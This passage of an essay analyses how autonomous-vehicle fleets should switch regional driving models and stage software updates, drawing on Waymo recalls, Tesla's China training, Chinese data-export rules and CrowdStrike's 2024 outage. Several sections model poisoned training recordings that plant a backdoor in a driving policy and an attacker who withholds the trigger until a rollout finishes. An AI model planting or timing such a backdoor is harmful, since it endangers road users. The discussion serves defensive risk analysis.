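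Finally, vehicles that cross a border need a rule for changing models. Switching in the middle of a junction could be dangerous, because the new model might not complete a manoeuvre the old one had begun. It is safer to switch only when the vehicle is parked, just as the robots in Wang and colleagues' experiment loaded new versions only between attempts. But then each model has to drive safely for some distance beyond its own region, and its developers have to test it there.

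The vehicle also needs both versions on board before it reaches the border, in case it has no connection, and it needs an accurate location. If a faulty map or location service reported that every vehicle in San Francisco was in Phoenix, they could all load the wrong model. This makes the switching system another shared component that can fail everywhere at once. Switching matters less for robotaxis that stay within one service area than for privately owned cars, which might cross from England to France in an afternoon and have to change from driving on the left to the right.

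### What Waymo and Tesla do

Waymo's public statements do not make clear whether its driving model differs between cities. Knutsson's *Waymo’s cheaper robotaxi tech could help expand rides fast* reports the company's claim that the sixth generation of its system, the Waymo Driver, will help it expand to more cities because it costs less and fits several types of vehicle. That claim is mainly about sensors and computers. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October. Its announcement, *From the road* (2026), described the cities as having "different personalities" but similar needs. The comparison concerned passengers, and the announcement did not mention regional models.

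The flooding recall is better evidence. It covered Waymo's driverless vehicles in every city, which suggests that they share most of their driving software. Waymo responded with weather controls and revised maps. Its system therefore looks most like one model with regional maps and settings, although a shared base with light regional fine-tuning would also fit these facts. The practices of Baidu and Wayve, a British driving-software company, are less clear.

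Tesla is more open about adapting its software, at least in China. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, still needs a human driver to watch the road. In February 2026, Tesla China vice-president Grace Tao said that the company had been adapting FSD to the local market and could now train it in China, according to Global Times' *Reports of Tesla shutting down Shanghai data center ‘false’*. The newspaper also cites a Chinese report that Tesla keeps all its Chinese data in the country and uses maps from Baidu. These are largely the company's own claims. As of August, the results had hardly reached customers. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Reportedly Says China FSD Work Continues After Website Omission* describes the Chinese version as limited and reports that Tesla had not opened subscriptions for it.

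Tesla separated its Chinese driving data for legal reasons. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Tesla, FSD için Çin’de yapay zeka eğitim merkezi açtı* explains that Tesla could not send the data to its computers in the United States, which put it at a disadvantage against Chinese companies that trained on local roads. The new training centre lets it train in China on recordings from its cars there.

None of these reports makes clear whether the Chinese version starts from the model that Tesla trained elsewhere. If it does, this is a shared base with regional fine-tuning. A defect in the American base could then affect the Chinese version, but poisoned recordings from Shanghai would affect only the Chinese version.

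### Where export rules force separation

China's rules on exporting driving data are currently closer to a demanding permit system than to the ban DonanımHaber describes. On 30 January 2026, eight Chinese government departments issued guidelines on sending vehicle data abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* provides an English translation. A company must pass a security assessment before it exports "important data". Giving engineers abroad remote access to data stored in China also counts as export, and a company can't split the data into smaller batches to stay below the limits.

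Huld's *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* explains that training data for driving models can easily qualify as important data. Under the guidelines, records of how drivers used the accelerator, brake and steering wheel become important data if a company combines them with camera images and radar data from outside the vehicle and the result could, for example, reveal a military area. They also qualify if they show at least 30 days of traffic across a prefecture, an area that often includes a large city and its surroundings. Huld thinks foreign car companies in China very likely handle such data, and warns that the export process can be slow and expensive.

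Exporting the trained model may also require permission. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* lists data that companies in the city's free-trade zone can export only under certain conditions. For automated driving, it requires a security assessment for sensor data from fleets of 100,000 vehicles or more, or from more than a certain length of road in one province. It also covers training data, source code and algorithm parameters that could affect China's technological strength or competitiveness. To add what its Chinese model had learned to a global model, a developer would have to export either the recordings or the parameters, and either could require an assessment. Some data from tests in Beijing's automated driving zone is exempt if the company has processed and registered it as required.

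There is also an exemption that could help repairs spread. According to Geopolitechs' translation, a company does not need an assessment for the source code of a wireless update that fixes a defect or carries out a recall, if it has filed the update with China's market regulator. It might still need an assessment for the driving recordings used to develop the repair, because the exemption is for code.

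European law can also restrict sending vehicle data to China. Geopolitechs notes that battery data linked to a vehicle's identification number may count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If so, companies can't send it to research centres in China without further legal steps, which slows their work on new versions. China and the EU have apparently agreed to set up a working group on vehicle data.

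These rules limit data exports, so they don't by themselves keep a corrupted foreign base model out of a country. They also divide fleets by country, not by city. A company's entire fleet in China could still run one policy, and a corrupted update could stop vehicles in Beijing and Wuhan on the same evening.

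## Update cadence

Even if one policy drives a whole country's fleet, the operator doesn't have to send each new version to every vehicle at once. Update cadence involves two separate choices: how often the developer releases a new version, and how far apart in time the machines receive it. A company could release a version every week and install it everywhere within an hour, or release one a year and take a month to send it out.

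When an operator staggers installations, part of the fleet still runs the older version while the new one spreads, so a corrupted update reaches the fleet in steps instead of all at once. This temporary diversity provides some of the protection of running two versions without the work of maintaining both permanently. But staggering also delays repairs, which leaves known defects in part of the fleet for longer.

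### Ten daily waves

Suppose an operator updates 300 vehicles of a 3,000-vehicle fleet each morning, and the new version is corrupted. On the second evening, a blackout makes every vehicle running that version fail, and the operator stops the release. The failure affects 600 vehicles, but it would have affected all 3,000 if the operator had updated the whole fleet on the first morning. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the staged release causes one twenty-fifth as much harm.

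Now suppose the new version is a sound repair for a known defect. The first 300 vehicles receive it on the first morning, the next 300 wait one day, and the last 300 wait nine days. Compared with repairing every vehicle at once, the fleet spends an extra

300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 13,500 vehicle-days

without the repair. If the defect causes one incident per 100,000 vehicle-days, the delay causes 0.135 extra incidents, or about one for every seven repairs sent this way.

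Protection against a corrupted version depends on how soon the operator notices the corruption. In the table, the operator moves every vehicle back to the older version at the end of the day it notices.

| Operator notices on | Vehicles with the corrupted version, ten waves | Vehicle-days driven with it, ten waves | Vehicle-days driven with it, whole fleet at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
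| Day 2 | 600 | 900 | 6,000 |
| Day 5 | 1,500 | 4,500 | 15,000 |
| Day 10 | 3,000 | 16,500 | 30,000 |

By the tenth day every vehicle has the corrupted version, so spacing out the update no longer limits how many can fail together. But because each vehicle received the update an average of 4.5 days later, the fleet spent 13,500 fewer vehicle-days running the corrupted version. When the release is a repair, the same delay means 13,500 more vehicle-days running the unrepaired version.

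Releasing an update in waves may prevent fewer scattered incidents than it appears to. If the operator notices a defect only after the fleet has driven 6,000 vehicle-days with it, that takes two days when every vehicle gets the update at once and six days when the release is split into ten waves. The number of scattered incidents is about the same in both cases. Spacing out the release helps more against simultaneous failures, because it limits how many vehicles a single event can affect.

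### When to send a repair slowly

A repair can itself be a corrupted update, so the operator has to weigh the known defect against an unknown one. Let h be the number of incidents per vehicle-day from the known defect, g the number that a corrupted repair would cause, and q the chance that the repair is corrupted. If the operator would notice a corrupted repair on the second day, ten waves save 6,000 − 900 = 5,100 vehicle-days of driving with it. Spacing then prevents more incidents than it causes if

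q · 5,100 · g > 13,500 · h

With a q of 1%, a corrupted repair has to be about 265 times as dangerous as the defect it was meant to fix.

| Known defect causes one incident per | Extra incidents while the repair spreads | Spacing pays if a corrupted repair causes more than one incident per |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 vehicle-days | 0.0135 | 3,800 vehicle-days |
| 100,000 vehicle-days | 0.135 | 380 vehicle-days |
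| 10,000 vehicle-days | 1.35 | 38 vehicle-days |
| 1,000 vehicle-days | 13.5 | 3.8 vehicle-days |

An operator should therefore release a repair quickly if the defect is dangerous and more slowly if it is minor. Faster detection also favours a quick release, at least when failures are scattered. If the operator would notice a corrupted repair on the first day, it could stop a fleet-wide release with almost as little harm as a staged one, and the corrupted repair would have to be 500 times as dangerous as the known defect to justify releasing it in ten waves.

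When failures happen together, faster detection makes spacing out updates more valuable. An operator that notices the problem on the first day has exposed 300 vehicles to a sudden event instead of 3,000, while one that notices on the fifth day has exposed 1,500. The inequality counts every incident equally, so it understates the benefit of spacing if harm grows faster than the number of failures.

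### How long Waymo's repairs took

The table uses Waymo's recall filings to show how long the company took to start sending each repair after the first event in the filing, and how long the repair then took to reach every affected vehicle.

| Defect | Vehicles | First event to start of repair | Start of repair to last vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | 9 days | 23 days |
| Utility pole | 672 | 8 days | 5 days |
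| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 23 months | 49 days |
| School buses | 3,067 | 44 days | 12 days |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 66 days | 13 days |

After two of its vehicles hit the towed pickup on 11 December 2023, Waymo began sending out the fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January. It could go slowly because it had judged the situation exceptionally rare and the collisions minor.

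Waymo updated its fleet faster the following spring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). One of its vehicles hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May. Every vehicle had new software by 3 June and a corrected map by 6 June.

The slowest repair was for collisions with gates and chains, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) traces back to December 2022. Waymo improved the software in several steps, and the last step took seven weeks to reach the whole fleet. Another such collision happened on 11 December 2024, five weeks into that release. The last of the 12 school-bus citations came on 14 November 2025, nine days into a twelve-day release. Neither filing gives the software version of the vehicle involved, so both vehicles may already have had the repair.

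In the school-bus case, spacing caused only a small part of the delay. No vehicle had the repair for the first 44 days, and if it then spread evenly, the average vehicle waited another six. At the known rate of one citation per 13,000 vehicle-days, those six days account for about 1.4 citations. Finding the defect two weeks earlier would have prevented about three citations.

Waymo also sent that repair as a hotfix, an urgent update outside its normal release schedule, so a company can send repairs without waiting for its next scheduled release. But the Austin school district complained that the updates were "not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

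An operator can partly avoid the choice between a fast repair and a cautious one by restricting where its vehicles drive. This lowers h, the danger of the known defect, while the repair spreads. After the construction-zone incidents in the Bay Area, Waymo restricted freeway driving from 19 May 2026, began sending the repair on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. A vehicle kept off freeways is unlikely to enter a freeway construction zone while it waits for its repair.

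Restrictions don't always prevent further incidents, though. After the Phoenix incidents in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had other measures in place, but the Bay Area incidents followed in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its vehicles were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It had introduced fleet-wide flood restrictions only weeks earlier. In November, three more vehicles entered a closed section of freeway near Burlingame, despite the earlier restriction and repair.

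A restriction sent to the whole fleet on one day loses the protection of a staggered rollout, so a mistake in it could affect every vehicle at once.

### Defects that appear after the last wave

Spacing out the waves helps only if the defect becomes noticeable before every vehicle has the new version. The school-bus defect apparently did not. The release that introduced it took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, much longer than the ten waves in the example take, and the first known failure came after that.

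If a corrupted version fails g times per vehicle-day, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n vehicle-days is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

In the first two days of the ten-wave release, the vehicles accumulate 900 vehicle-days on the new version. A defect that causes one failure per 100 vehicle-days will almost certainly appear in that time. One that causes a failure every 1,000 vehicle-days has a 59% chance of appearing, and one as rare as the school-bus citations has a 7% chance. A single failure may not be enough to show that the update is at fault. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus defect in October, while analysing an increase in school-bus incidents.

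Rare conditions are even harder to catch before the last wave. If a city has a major flood or blackout about once a year, there is about a 2.5% chance of one in the nine days before that wave. For an even chance, the operator would have to spread the release over about 250 days. A repair sent in 253 equal daily waves would leave 378,000 vehicle-days unrepaired, or nearly four extra incidents at one per 100,000 vehicle-days. With a new release every eleven weeks, several releases would also be spreading at once, and the operator would have most of the drawbacks of permanent diversity.

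An attacker who controls a backdoor's cue can withhold it until the release is complete. Waymo's recall filings give the date by which every vehicle had each repair. Releasing the update in ten daily waves would then delay the attack by nine days without making it smaller. The delay still helps if engineers are examining the new version during that time, or if something similar to the cue triggers the defect early.

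The older version may not be a safe fallback. Suppose a company releases a version every month and trains each one on all the recordings it has collected. If an attacker adds poisoned recordings in January, the February version and every later one can learn the backdoor. During the March release, the fleet may then be running two versions with the same backdoor, and returning to the February version wouldn't remove it. The company would have to return to a version trained before January, which it could do only if it knew when the poisoning began and had kept a version from before then.

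Temporary diversity therefore protects best against faults that are new in the latest release, such as the school-bus defect, which the previous release did not have. It also helps if an attacker breaks into the company's server and replaces the finished model, because the older files already on the vehicles are unaffected.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's faulty file of July 2024 crashed computers soon after they received it, so sending it to a small first wave of computers would have easily revealed the defect. The company already released changes to its core Windows code in phases, but it handled content updates like this file differently, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. It sends 10 to 12 content updates a day in response to new threats.

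After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted a canary deployment, in which a small group of machines receives an update first. In its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), the company also promised closer monitoring while an update spreads in stages to other machines. According to its *Executive Summary* (2024), by 6 August new content had to pass through successive groups of machines, called "deployment rings", before general release. The same summary says that many computers were back online within hours of the outage, and that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online ten days later.

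Sending a repair to a canary group first adds little delay. If an operator repairs 30 of its 3,000 vehicles and the rest a day later, the fleet accumulates 2,970 vehicle-days without the repair, compared with 13,500 for ten daily waves. But a one-day test on 30 vehicles reliably catches only frequent failures. It has a 96% chance of exposing a defect that makes one vehicle in ten fail each day, but only a 3% chance if the defect affects one in a thousand. An operator can combine the two methods, using a small group to catch obvious faults and then releasing in larger waves.

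CrowdStrike also gave customers control over when and where they receive content updates. Customers can now stay on a chosen version, according to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*. An airline could update its office computers a day before its check-in desks. These choices spread installations out even if CrowdStrike doesn't stagger them, unless nearly every customer keeps the default setting. Customers who wait go longer without protection against the newest attacks.

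The company's software can now also detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode. This reduces the harm a bad update does to the machines that receive it, which spacing out updates can't do. A robotaxi would need a safeguard that detects more than computer crashes, because a policy that drives past a school bus doesn't crash the computer it runs on.

### Frequent small releases and rare large ones

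The more often a company releases new versions, the less it can stagger their installation. If it releases r versions a day and each takes T days to reach every machine, about r × T rollouts are in progress at any time. At CrowdStrike's rate of 10 to 12 a day, a ten-day rollout would mean 100 to 120 overlapping updates. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the robots received new versions so often that spreading each installation over days would have defeated the purpose of live learning.

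More frequent releases also create more chances for corruption to enter, but only from some sources. Suppose that preparing and sending out a release has a 1% chance of corrupting it, for example because someone packages the wrong file. A company that releases weekly then has a 41% chance of at least one corrupted release in a year, and one that releases quarterly has a 4% chance. Poisoned recordings, however, accumulate with the data regardless of how often a company releases. If each week's recordings have a 1% chance of containing enough poison to matter, the yearly risk is about 41% for both companies, because each quarterly release includes thirteen weeks of recordings.

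Less frequent releases leave more time to gather evidence on each version. A fleet of 3,800 vehicles drives about 4 million miles in a week and 52 million in a quarter. In the earlier safety calculation, a new version that was 99% certain to be no worse than its predecessor still needed 19 million miles of its own. With quarterly releases, a version would reach that distance in about a month. With weekly releases, it would be replaced after about 4 million miles.

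A company that releases weekly can reasonably require less evidence for a small change to hand-written code, but not for a small update to a learned policy, because a little new data can change the policy's behaviour a great deal in one kind of scene, as the poisoning experiments showed. Small doubts also add up. If the company is 99% certain that each weekly version is no worse than the one before, and these doubts are independent, it can be only 59% certain that none of a year's 52 releases made the policy worse. Weekly comparisons could miss a gradual decline, so engineers should also compare new versions with a fixed older one.

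Small releases do make causes easier to trace. Suppose developers make ten changes a week and a release has a defect. Engineers can look for the cause by removing half the suspected changes, testing again, and continuing with whichever half contains the fault. They need at most four tests for the ten changes in a weekly release and eight for the 130 in a quarterly one. For a learned policy, each test may involve retraining the model, so four extra tests could take days. The search is less reliable if the defect comes from two changes together, or from a new change and an old feature, as it did with the school buses.

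A defect that has to wait for the next scheduled release stays in the fleet for an average of half a week with weekly releases and six and a half weeks with quarterly ones. Hotfixes remove most of this difference once engineers have a repair. A company could therefore release new policy versions rarely and send repairs as needed, although it would have less time to test the repairs.

### What update and recall rules require

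UN Regulation No. 156 sets common rules for vehicle software updates and the systems manufacturers use to manage them. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). The EU has required compliance for all new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all newly produced vehicles since July 2024.

The software company itemis explains that a manufacturer must assess whether each update changes anything the authorities approved. An over-the-air update must not make the vehicle unsafe during installation, and if the update fails, the vehicle must end up in a safe state. The manufacturer must also tell the user what the update is for and what it does. According to the safety-testing company UL, the management system must also identify the vehicles an update is meant for and check that it is compatible with the rest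 of their software and equipment.

A corrupted policy could meet these requirements. It can install without error, so the rule about failed updates would not apply, and it can be fully compatible with a vehicle while making that vehicle dangerous. The records would show afterwards which vehicles had the bad version. But none of these duties limits how many vehicles receive an update at once, so manufacturers appear free to choose how to space updates across a fleet. An authority's review of an important change could delay a release, but would delay it for every vehicle equally.

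The rules are still changing. According to a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), manufacturers may have to change their management systems to meet a new series of amendments.

The United States does not apply Regulation 156. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new technologies in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its safety standards, and the agency investigates possible defects later.

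A recall usually comes too late to influence how a company spaces the stages of an over-the-air repair. Waymo had repaired every vehicle with the towed-pickup defect by 12 January 2024, but its recall report is dated 13 February (NHTSA, 2024). For the defect involving gates and chains, Waymo decided on a recall four months after the repair had reached the whole fleet. On 6 November 2026, it finished an update that helps its vehicles follow police officers' hand signals, and it filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times.

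Recalls also push companies to repair every affected vehicle. An operator that kept some vehicles on the older version as a precaution would leave them with a known safety defect. Regulators can restrict the fleet until the repair is finished and proven. California's motor vehicle department has barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows that its corrections work. The order limits where the vehicles may drive but does not require Waymo to send the corrected software to a few of them first.
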